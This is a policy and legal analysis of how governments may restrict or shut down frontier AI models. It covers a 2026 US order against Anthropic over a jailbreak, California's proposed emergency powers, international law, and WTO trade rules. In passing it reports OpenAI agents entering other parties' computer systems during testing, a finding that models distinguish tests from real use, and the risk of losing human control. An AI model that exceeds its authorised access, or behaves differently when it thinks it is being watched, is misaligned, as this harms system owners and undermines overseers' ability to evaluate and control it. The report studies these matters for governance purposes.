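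According to Lau and colleagues, the planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build new models. Neither measure is a shutdown power. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Any bill not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

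### The June order and the California design compared

| | June 2026 order | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Concern about a jailbreak; no published threshold | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control, if the company cannot or will not act |
| Evidence | None in the letter; verbal account to the company | Must be "compelling"; the company can dispute it in court |
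| Scope | Two models and all foreign nationals; in practice, every user | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Duration | 18 days, until the department withdrew it | Until the imminent danger has passed |
| Review | No review by other departments; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | Court review while the order is in force; an official investigation afterwards |
| Notice to other states | None reported | None mentioned in the governor's announcement |

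The June order would probably have failed California's test, because the known evidence of catastrophe was limited and a narrower measure was available. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, so officials could have told Anthropic to do the same with more kinds of coding request until the new classifier was ready. Officials may have had intelligence that they could not publish, but the Californian rules would have required them to convince a judge of it.

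Neither design deals with other countries. The European Commission's power to restrict a model covers only the EU market, whereas a Californian order to halt one of OpenAI's models could also cut off users in Seoul and Amsterdam. Officials could notify foreign governments as they issue the order, without delaying it. Hospitals and banks abroad would then at least know whether to expect an outage of hours or weeks.

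### Arbitrary power and the cost of delay

Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the government used its fastest and least accountable instrument. Anthropic argues that no known model resists every jailbreak, so treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

If officials don't have to state a threshold, it is also hard to rule out that they acted on a grudge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. These facts do not prove a bad motive, and the request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about cyberattacks. A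 published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials were treating the two companies alike.

Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A single score would not settle every case. The Amazon technique, for example, added almost no capability on Anthropic's evidence, but it took only a simple request. California's trigger is also partly vague, because SB 53 puts numbers on catastrophic risk but not on a "serious risk" of losing human control.

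Supporters of emergency powers reply that waiting can do more harm than acting mistakenly. "California isn't waiting until it is too late," Newsom said in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), his office argues that dangerous incidents will become more frequent if the state has no authority to act.

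Shutting down a model is worthwhile if the chance that it will otherwise cause a disaster, multiplied by the harm from that disaster, is greater than the cost of the shutdown. For example, if a shutdown costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost $100 billion, officials should act when they put the chance of disaster above 1%, even though most orders issued near that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary.

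But an official who imagines a large enough disaster can justify any shutdown this way, so someone else needs to check the estimate of *p*. The losses from the shutdown also grow each day, while testers learn more about the danger. The case for acting without review therefore weakens after the first hours.

Many critics accept that governments need some power of this kind. Anthropic itself wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written before the June order, proposes that regulators test models before release and hold back any that cross a defined threshold of harm. Users would then not lose a service they already relied on. But some dangers appear only during training or after release, as in the 2026 incidents, and governments would still need emergency orders for those.

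## Does international law require a state to wait?

The June order against Anthropic and California's proposed shutdown power both rest on domestic law. A government that has joined no treaty on the matter does not have to wait for an international agreement before taking such measures, though other countries might object that it should have. International law leaves states free to legislate unless a rule forbids it, and no general rule forbids a state to act while others are still negotiating. The law limits how far a national rule can reach into other countries, and some lawyers argue that it may also oblige a state to act.

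### The *Lotus* judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight people on board. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court there sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France protested that Turkey could not try a foreigner for an act on a French ship unless it could point to a rule of international law that allowed it.

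The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote, after the judges split evenly. The majority reasoned that international law comes from the consent of states and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". This meant France had to show that international law prohibited what Turkey had done, and it could not.

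The majority distinguished making law from enforcing it. A state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, for example by sending police or inspectors there. At home, however, it has wide discretion to apply its laws to events abroad. The judges added that governments negotiate treaties to narrow this discretion. On that view, states keep their freedom to regulate frontier models until they agree to give some of it up.

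The Dutch judge Loder took the opposite view in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, arguing that no state's criminal law can have binding effect outside its territory. States later reversed the result for collisions at sea, and under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute. States needed a treaty to make this change, which fits the majority's reasoning.

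Many lawyers now think the *Lotus* judgment gives states too much freedom, so a state that regulates AI would be unwise to rely on it alone. Governments usually defend a law on foreign conduct by showing a genuine connection between that conduct and their country.

### Which connections count

Territory is the strongest connection, covering any developer, data centre or sale inside the country. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States could therefore require an American developer to test a model trained in the Gulf. Nationality alone was enough for the Commerce Department's June letter, which addressed an American company.

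A state can also base jurisdiction on effects within its territory. In the *Lotus* case, the officer was on a French ship, but people died on a Turkish one, which the judges treated as Turkish territory. The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian health-statistics portal. Australia could apply its computer-crime law even if everyone responsible was in California, though it would need American help to arrest anyone.

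Effects within a state's territory are a weaker ground for regulating conduct abroad when the harm is only a possibility. Governments have used this ground most in competition law, where the EU's highest court asked in its 2017 *Intel* judgment whether the conduct would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the Union. A training run in California might one day lead to harm in Seoul, but the effect would be neither immediate nor certain. South Korea would be stretching this ground well beyond its usual use if it relied on it to ban the training run.

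The last ground, the protective principle, covers a small group of acts against a state's vital interests, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency. Even Loder mentioned an exception for offences against a state's security or credit. A government could invoke the principle against someone abroad who used a model to attack its power grid. The principle fits a developer badly, because a company that trains a model for general sale is not targeting any particular state.

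### Regulating conduct abroad, or setting conditions for entry

Conditions for entry to a market can depend on what a company did abroad. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this *territorial extension*. Something inside the territory, such as a sale, triggers the law, and the regulator then takes account of what happened abroad. An extraterritorial law, by contrast, places duties on people who have no relevant connection with the territory.

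The EU often applies its rules to conduct outside its territory. In *Zuchtvieh* (2015), a case about a shipment of cattle from Germany to Uzbekistan, its highest court held that EU animal welfare rules applied to the whole journey, including the part outside the Union, because the journey had begun inside it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* quotes Scott's conclusion from the case that EU law contains no presumption against extending its rules in this way. The court was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019), which concerned a person's right to have links removed from search results. It declined to hold that EU law always requires Google to remove the links worldwide, because countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently, but it let member states order worldwide removal.

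*The European Union experience of extraterritoriality* criticizes the EU's regulation of conduct abroad, arguing that the EU justifies it mostly by reading the territorial principle very broadly. The criticism has some force, because almost any large company sells something in Europe, and the EU can then use that sale as grounds for regulating nearly everything the company does. Foreign governments have sometimes refused to accept such rules, as they did when the EU charged airlines for emissions outside its airspace.

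How a state words a safety-test requirement therefore matters. Suppose South Korea worries about a Californian developer and considers three versions of a rule:

- The developer may sell a model in Korea only if it tested that model during training and files the results. This is territorial extension, because the sale triggers the duty, and general international law allows it.
- A developer that sells any model in Korea must test all its models, including those it never offers there. The trigger is still in Korea, but much of the regulated conduct has nothing to do with the sale. Korea could answer that a model still in testing can break into Korean computers, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere in 2026. Lawyers would disagree about whether that is enough.
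- Nobody anywhere may train a large model without testing it. For a company with no business in Korea, the rule has no territorial trigger at all, and Korea would have to rely on possible effects or on its vital interests.

The first version also makes a market rule less likely to come too late. By asking for evidence from the training period, Korea gives developers a reason to run the tests before the model is finished, though not if they never plan to sell in Korea.

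In every version, Korea has to enforce the rule at home, for example by blocking the sale or fining the developer's Korean representative. If American law stopped the company from handing over its test results, Korea could still refuse the model, and the company would have to give up the Korean market.

### Would a national rule interfere in another state's affairs?

The principle of non-intervention forbids states from coercing one another on matters that each may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. A developer's home government might complain that a state with a large market is dictating its AI policy.

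The ICJ considered economic pressure in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and finally banned all trade with it. The court condemned American support for armed rebels but did not regard the economic measures as a breach of the principle of non-intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. It did find that the trade ban broke a friendship treaty between the two countries.

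If a total embargo was not unlawful intervention, a safety test for one product is very unlikely to be. The judgment also weakens any complaint about the June order under general international law. The Dutch users who lost Fable 5 had no right to continued access to an American service unless a treaty or contract gave them one. The answer might differ if a government cut off hospitals in another country to make that country change its vote at the UN, because that would be an attempt to coerce another state. Governments disagree, however, about when economic pressure becomes unlawful.

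### Duties to consult and negotiate

A state may have to talk to its neighbours before it acts, but that is a much lighter duty than waiting for their agreement. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) dealt with this difference. France wanted to use a Pyrenean lake's waters for hydroelectric power. Spain feared harm to the river that flowed from the lake across the border, and argued that an 1866 treaty required its prior agreement.

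In the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)*, the arbitrators rejected Spain's claim that France needed its prior agreement, because this would have given Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory. France still had to consult Spain and take its interests into account in good faith. The award gives examples of bad faith, including breaking off discussions without justification, causing abnormal delays and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. France's good faith was clear because it had offered to return the same amount of water to the river before the river reached Spain.

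The ICJ took a stricter view of a unilateral project on the Danube in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams, and Hungary abandoned its part of the work. Czechoslovakia then built its own version and diverted most of the river. The court held that Hungary had no right to abandon the work. It also held that Czechoslovakia could lawfully build its alternative but not operate it, because doing so deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. The court told both countries to return to negotiations.

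Both cases concerned two neighbours, a shared river and an existing treaty. A government that requires safety tests on AI takes nothing comparable from another state. Talking to other states first is still sensible, and trade law may require it, as the *Shrimp-Turtle* ruling suggests.

Some treaties require a state to wait. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that Uruguay should not have authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina while the consultation procedure in their river treaty was still running. But the treaty set a time limit for negotiations, and once that had passed, Uruguay was free to build, even though Argentina still objected and had taken the dispute to court.

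Talks without such a treaty do not create the duty. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, asked the ICJ to find that decades of discussions had obliged Chile to negotiate over access to the sea. The court refused in 2018 because it found no sign that Chile had meant to bind itself legally, either in the two governments' exchanges or in the regional resolutions urging them to talk. The single session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI is much weaker evidence of an obligation than Bolivia had.

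Even a direct request from the General Assembly would probably not legally oblige a state to wait. In 1969 the Assembly declared, by 62 votes to 28, that states should not mine the deep seabed until they had agreed on an international regime. The United States denied that the resolution was binding. It passed its own mining law in 1980, while UN negotiations on the regime were still under way, and several other industrial countries did the same within two years. Many developing countries protested, but no court ordered the laws' repeal.

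### When a state has signed but not ratified

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided this is not unduly delayed.

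Such an obligation can lead a court to annul a state's measures, as happened to the EU. In December 1993 the EU imposed a 4.9% tariff on gearboxes from a General Motors factory in Austria. It had already approved a free-trade agreement that banned such tariffs and took effect days later. The EU's General Court annulled the tariff in 1997, relying on the principle of good faith behind Article 18.

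Article 18 most obviously applies to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which several states have signed but not ratified. But a strict national rule on frontier models would be unlikely to defeat the purpose of a treaty that protects human rights. The convention requires parties to consider whether certain uses of AI need "a moratorium or ban". A signatory would be more likely to breach Article 18 by doing something the convention is meant to prevent, such as building an AI system to persecute a minority.

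A future treaty that capped the size of training runs would work in the same way. A signatory might defeat the treaty's purpose by rushing to finish a much larger run before the cap applied, but not by adopting a lower cap at home. Stricter national rules could conflict with the treaty if it also guaranteed other countries access to models. The Finnish and Norwegian statement of September is not a treaty, so it creates no duty of this kind.

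### Must a state prevent harm abroad?

International law may also give a state reason not to wait. A state must take care that activities on its territory, including those of private companies, do not seriously harm other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the idea to a 1928 arbitration.

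The best-known early case is *Trail Smelter*. Fumes from a metal smelter in Canada had damaged farms and forests across the American border. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, when the damage is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They ordered controls on the smelter as well as compensation. Such evidence is rarely available before a new technology has caused harm.

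Later cases placed more weight on prevention. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, including by supervising private operators. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes proper care does not breach it merely because harm occurs. Argentina lost on this point because it could not show that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence over pollution.

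The ICJ's climate opinion of 23 July 2025 made the duty more demanding. The court concluded that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private companies inadequately, as Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) highlights. These obligations also bind states outside the main climate treaties, according to UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from the UN's information office in Brussels. Foster (2025), a law professor at Auckland, reads the opinion as covering the production of fossil fuels as well as their use.

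A state may also be in breach before anyone proves that it caused damage. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, proof of causation matters for compensation, but other states can demand an end to the breach without it. That would be important for AI, since proof may come only after the disaster that governments want to prevent. However, the opinion is advisory, and it rests on decades of climate treaties and a scientific consensus that AI lacks.

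### How far do lawyers extend the duty to AI?

Some scholars already apply the duty to AI. Coco and Dias (2023), in *‘Handle with Care’*, examine what due diligence requires of states that employ AI technologies. The nearest comparison is harm through computer networks, which also crosses borders without anything physical moving. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, considers how the court's reasoning would apply to cyber operations.

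The Lieber Institute also quotes a 2021 article that takes a much narrower view, under which states have no general duty to prevent or even monitor harmful activity in cyberspace and must act only when they actually know of a serious case. UNIDIR notes that states have accepted due diligence in this field as part of a voluntary framework, and that only some regard it as binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, so governments may get a clearer statement, though probably not soon.

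Under the narrow view, the United States breached no obligation in the July and September incidents if its officials did not know that OpenAI's agents were entering other people's systems. Under the broader view, it should have asked whether tests of such agents could get out of control and required developers to contain them. Even then, Australia's claim would be weak, because the agent reached no sensitive personal data and the harm was probably not serious enough.

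A second incident would be harder to excuse because the United States now knows what these systems can do and the companies have issued their own warnings. Those warnings make it difficult for a home government to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat the companies' warnings as a reason for urgent legal work on AI regulation.

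The duty falls mainly on the United States and China, as the developers' home states. It gives a country such as the Netherlands a reason to complain about weak regulation elsewhere, but requires little of that country at home. Enforcement is also doubtful, because the International Court of Justice can hear a claim only against a state that has consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction.

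### Does precaution permit action or require it?

The precautionary principle holds that states may take protective action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. Its most influential version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, provides that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Small island states had argued for the principle in the climate talks of the time, where Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

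Policymakers face a similar problem with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. The report also finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. More testing may therefore fail to settle how dangerous a model is.

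In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. They contend that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law because it has spread from environmental law into treaties on health, chemicals and biotechnology. They combine it with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, they argue, these mean that if many experts consider a catastrophe possible, disagreement among experts does not excuse a government's inaction.

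Some case law supports a precautionary approach. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution when it found that Romania had violated residents' rights by failing to assess industrial risks properly or inform the public. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2011 that states must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks" from the seabed miners they sponsor. Warnings about loss of control over AI could arguably meet that test.

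Druzin and colleagues also cite several authorities that give the argument less support. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as a general rule. The seabed chamber went only slightly further in 2011, when it saw a trend towards such recognition.

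There is also disagreement about what the precautionary principle requires. On the weaker reading, it justifies a restriction but does not require one. On the strongest, it shifts the burden of proof, so a developer would have to show that a model is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues favour this for AI because developers hold most of the information, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to shift the burden in *Pulp Mills*. The American scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both.

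The claim that every state must already regulate frontier AI is therefore more an argument about what the law should be than a description of what it is. The weaker reading is much easier to defend, but it adds little for a state not bound by a relevant treaty, which is free to act anyway. It is useful when a state has promised to keep its market open and must justify an exception on incomplete evidence.

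## Do trade agreements allow a state to restrict foreign AI models?

Most states have promised to keep their markets open to at least some foreign AI products. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and its agreements limit how they may restrict each other's goods and services. A member may still restrict a foreign model if its promises do not cover the model or if one of several exceptions justifies the restriction. According to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), no government had yet brought a WTO dispute over an AI measure. The tests for whether a restriction is allowed therefore come from disputes on other subjects, such as shrimp, gambling, rail freight and steel.

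### Is a model a good or a service?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds rules on mandatory product requirements, such as safety standards. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services and is more lenient, because many of its obligations apply only where a government has accepted them.

When a customer in Seoul uses a model on a server in Ireland, only questions and answers cross the border. The supplier is almost certainly providing a service, and the GATS covers services regardless of the technology used to supply them. A robot or toy with a model inside is a good. Downloaded weights are harder to classify because the user keeps a complete copy, as with a program on a disc, but receives no physical object.

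WTO members have disagreed since 1998 over whether downloaded software is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a general classification of generative AI as goods is legally untenable, and analyses national AI rules mainly under the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services. The EU has been more cautious. In 2021 it notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee, which deals with rules on goods, although the Act also covers software supplied without any physical product. A government that restricts downloadable models would be wise to notify its rule to the committee too, and to make sure the rule complies with both the GATS and the TBT Agreement.

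The TBT Agreement does not fit even devices that contain AI very well. 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, writes in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that its drafters had in mind physical goods with fixed characteristics, whereas AI can change. A toaster that passes a safety test will be the same next year, but a developer can change the model inside a robot overnight.

### What have governments promised?

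Under the GATS, each government lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In those sectors it may not impose quotas (the *market access* duty) or treat foreign suppliers worse than its own (*national treatment*), except where it wrote limits into its list. The WTO reports that 84 of the 141 lists (counting the EU's as one) include computer services, and 53 of those cover the whole sector. A government that has not listed computer services may close that market to foreign models, but it must normally treat all other WTO members alike.

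Most governments wrote their lists in the 1990s. 經貿法訊 (2024), a newsletter from a trade-law centre at Taiwan's National Chengchi University, notes that they might now claim they could not have foreseen generative AI. China made a similar argument about music, saying that its commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings to foreign companies covered only physical products such as discs. In 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled that such general terms can come to cover new things, including music sent over the internet. The term "data processing services" is at least as general. However, a model that gives legal or medical advice might belong to another sector, such as legal or medical services, which fewer governments have opened.

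A government can breach a trade commitment it did not know it had made. The United States had listed "other recreational services" in its trade commitments, and Antigua and Barbuda argued that this category included gambling. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body agreed and held that American bans on online betting amounted to a quota of zero. The United States then had to rely on an exception to defend the bans.

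### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT (goods) and Article XIV of the GATS (services) contain general exceptions that work in nearly the same way. A government must first show that its measure serves a listed aim, such as protecting public morals or human life and health. The GATS also lists public order, but only for a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons would easily fit the health exception. A rule against AI-written propaganda would probably have to rely on public order or public morals.

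For these aims, the measure must also be *necessary*. WTO adjudicators weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. They then ask whether a less trade-restrictive measure that would have given the same protection was reasonably available. Each government chooses its own level of protection. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body held in 2001 that France could aim to stop the spread of the health risk altogether. It also held that a government may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. A government that regulates frontier models therefore does not have to wait until experts agree.

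Finally, a government must not apply its measure as a disguised restriction on trade or in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail", in the words of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. The American defence in *US–Gambling* failed on this point. The Appellate Body accepted that the bans on online gambling were necessary to protect public morals. But another American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that the bans applied equally to them. Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. A government that tests foreign models but exempts its own start-ups would also have trouble showing that it treats foreign and domestic companies equally.

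### What *Shrimp-Turtle* requires before a state acts alone

The United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, even though the fishing took place abroad. The case is therefore a useful precedent for a rule about how a developer trains a model in another country.

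The United States lost because of how it applied the ban. It in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, and it rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even when boats had caught them with the right equipment. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but gave the complainants four months. Countries that applied for certification received no formal hearing and no written reasons for refusals. The United States also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants.

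American officials then revised the rules to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that the United States could not keep the ban without concluding an agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected this argument because such a requirement would have given every country in the talks a veto. The United States only had to make serious efforts in good faith to negotiate an agreement, much as the *Lake Lanoux* arbitrators had required of France.

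*US–Gambling* further limits the duty to negotiate. A panel had faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua before it banned online betting. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, reasoning that talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative to a ban. Together, the cases suggest that a government need not negotiate before every safety measure. But if it negotiates with some affected countries, it should make the others a comparable offer. A state that discussed its AI tests with the United States but refused to meet with China would be vulnerable to a Chinese complaint.

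### The security exceptions

Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV *bis* of the GATS let a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) calls the services version a "broad carve-out", but that exception applies only in listed situations, including those involving nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or another "emergency in international relations". Another provision covers action to carry out UN Charter obligations on peace and security. A Security Council order against a dangerous model would therefore override these trade obligations.

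In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained about Russia's limits on Ukrainian freight bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia relied on the emergency clause and argued that only it could decide whether the clause applied. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it said covers armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine clearly qualified. The panel ruled for Russia, leaving it wide discretion over what its security needed, provided it acted in good faith and the restrictions had a plausible link to the emergency.

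The United States lost four cases over the same clause in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that worldwide overproduction threatened the industries its military depended on. Panels in the cases, brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, found that overproduction was not a grave enough emergency for the clause to apply. The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs.

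A government could probably use the clause to block a model that a hostile state was using to attack its power grid. It would have more difficulty using the clause if it only feared that a future model might escape control, because that danger does not arise from a crisis between states. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation*, which criticises a digital trade agreement that copies these clauses, calls the clause "extremely limited". The United States holds that governments judge their own security needs and that the WTO cannot review those judgments, in which case the limits would hardly matter.

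The security clauses also matter for exports. The GATT generally forbids export bans on goods, and China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. The GATS mainly protects foreign service suppliers rather than foreign customers, so Dutch users who lost access to Fable 5 in June would have had little basis for a claim under it.

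### Standards and urgent measures

For goods, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement is the closest thing in trade law to a duty to wait. It requires governments to base mandatory product requirements on relevant international standards where these exist or "their completion is imminent". A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim.

The article is about technical standards, so UN talks on a treaty do not trigger it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published dozens of AI standards, but a standard that covers only part of the problem does not stop a government from regulating the rest. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work but not how a laboratory would measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If a standard for such tests were close to completion, a government would need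 to use it or explain why it was unsuitable.

When a draft requirement departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, governments must also publish the draft, notify other WTO members, allow time for comments and take those comments into account. The comment period is usually 60 days, and companies then normally get six months to adapt.

Article 2.10 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* lets a government skip the steps required before adoption if urgent problems of safety, health or national security "arise or threaten to arise". The word "threaten" means that the government can act before anyone is hurt. It must then notify the other members immediately, explain the urgency and consider their comments. A government that issued an emergency order like the one against Anthropic could notify other countries in the same way. Under the GATS, a government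 must publish a measure by the time it takes effect, except in an emergency, but generally does not have to seek comments on a draft.

### Provisional measures and economic safeguards

Article 5.7 of the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) is the best WTO model for a temporary measure under uncertainty. It lets a government act when scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment. The government must base the measure on the information available, seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 2006 a WTO panel found that several European bans on genetically modified crops did not qualify. Governments cannot use the article for AI, because the agreement covers only risks from pests, diseases and unsafe food or feed. An AI law could still copy the article's conditions, so that a ban lapsed unless officials had gathered new evidence.

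The GATT's safeguard clause, Article XIX, protects companies rather than the public. A government may restrict imports temporarily if an unforeseen surge causes serious injury to domestic producers of similar or competing goods. A country with no AI industry has no producers to protect, and a dangerous model may arrive without any surge in imports. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, from the Yale Journal of International Law, concludes that current WTO rules, including those on safeguards, are also inadequate for economic disruption from AI that affects many sectors at once.

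Trade in services has no safeguard clause. Article X of the GATS required members to negotiate one, with the results to take effect by the start of 1998. They missed that deadline and several later ones, and have never agreed on a text.

A government can instead change or withdraw its commitment under Article XXI of the GATS. It must give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with the affected members. The United States began this process for gambling in 2007, after losing a WTO dispute to Antigua. The process is too slow for an emergency, but a state that expected to restrict foreign models for years could use it.

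### Can a regulator ask for the source code?

Several trade agreements stop a government from demanding a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of allowing the program to be sold. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada goes further by also protecting algorithms in the code.

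These clauses also contain exceptions for regulators. The North American agreement lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if the regulator prevents leaks. This would cover an inquiry into one model after an accident, but it might not cover a rule that every developer must hand over its code before release, because the exception is for particular cases. The EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom has an exception for rules on the safety of users online, but that may not cover rules on a model that helps attackers harm people who have never used it.

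At the WTO in 2022, China asked the EU to drop provisions in the draft AI Act that would give authorities access to source code. The EU replied that authorities needed the access to check high-risk systems and would have to make a reasoned request for it. The two sides discussed the matter in the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, and it did not become a formal dispute.

Source-code clauses do not rule out testing, because a laboratory can examine a model by giving it tasks and studying the answers, without seeing any code. If testers also need the model's weights, those are probably not source code, because they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a programmer. No tribunal has ruled on this question.

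The number of such clauses may also grow more slowly than their supporters once expected. The United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the WTO's e-commerce talks in 2023, and negotiators left the clause out of the text they published in 2024. By May 2026, 60 members had agreed to the resulting arrangement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

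### A ban on models without an independent safety test

Suppose a country with no frontier developer bans frontier models until an independent laboratory has tested them for dangerous capabilities. Developers in California and China object, and their governments threaten to complain.

The GATS applies to models that customers use over the internet. If the country never listed computer services in its commitments, it only has to treat all WTO members alike and publish the rule. If it did list them, the complainants would argue that the ban is a quota of zero, as in *US–Gambling*. The country could answer that a developer can enter the market by passing the test, but this argument would be much weaker if no laboratory was ready to carry out tests when the ban began.

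The complainants could also point out that the ban affects only foreign companies, since the country has no frontier developer of its own. The rule should therefore also apply to any future domestic model. If the rule still breached a commitment, the country would invoke the general exceptions, arguing that the test protects human life and health.

To argue that the restriction is unnecessary, the complainants would propose milder measures. Warning labels would do little to stop someone who wanted to misuse the model, and relying on the company's own tests would let it judge its own product. A proposal to accept tests from a competent foreign body, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, would be harder to reject. The country should accept these results if they are as reliable as its own, and it could let developers keep offering functions that testers had already cleared.

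*Shrimp-Turtle* suggests that officials running the scheme should accept different test methods that give equal assurance, set the same deadline for every country, hear from developers before refusing a model, and give written reasons for any refusal. They should also offer the United States and China similar talks, but need not wait for either to agree.

The TBT Agreement also applies to robots and other devices. The country would have to check for international standards and notify its draft, or rely on Article 2.10 if the danger was urgent. The same precautions would be sensible for downloaded weights, since a panel might treat them as goods. Source-code clauses do not prevent the laboratory from testing models by using them.

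The ban would probably survive a challenge on these terms. A ban on Chinese models alone would be much harder to defend, because it would single out one WTO member while leaving equally capable American models on sale. The country would probably have to invoke the security exception and show an actual emergency in its relations with China.

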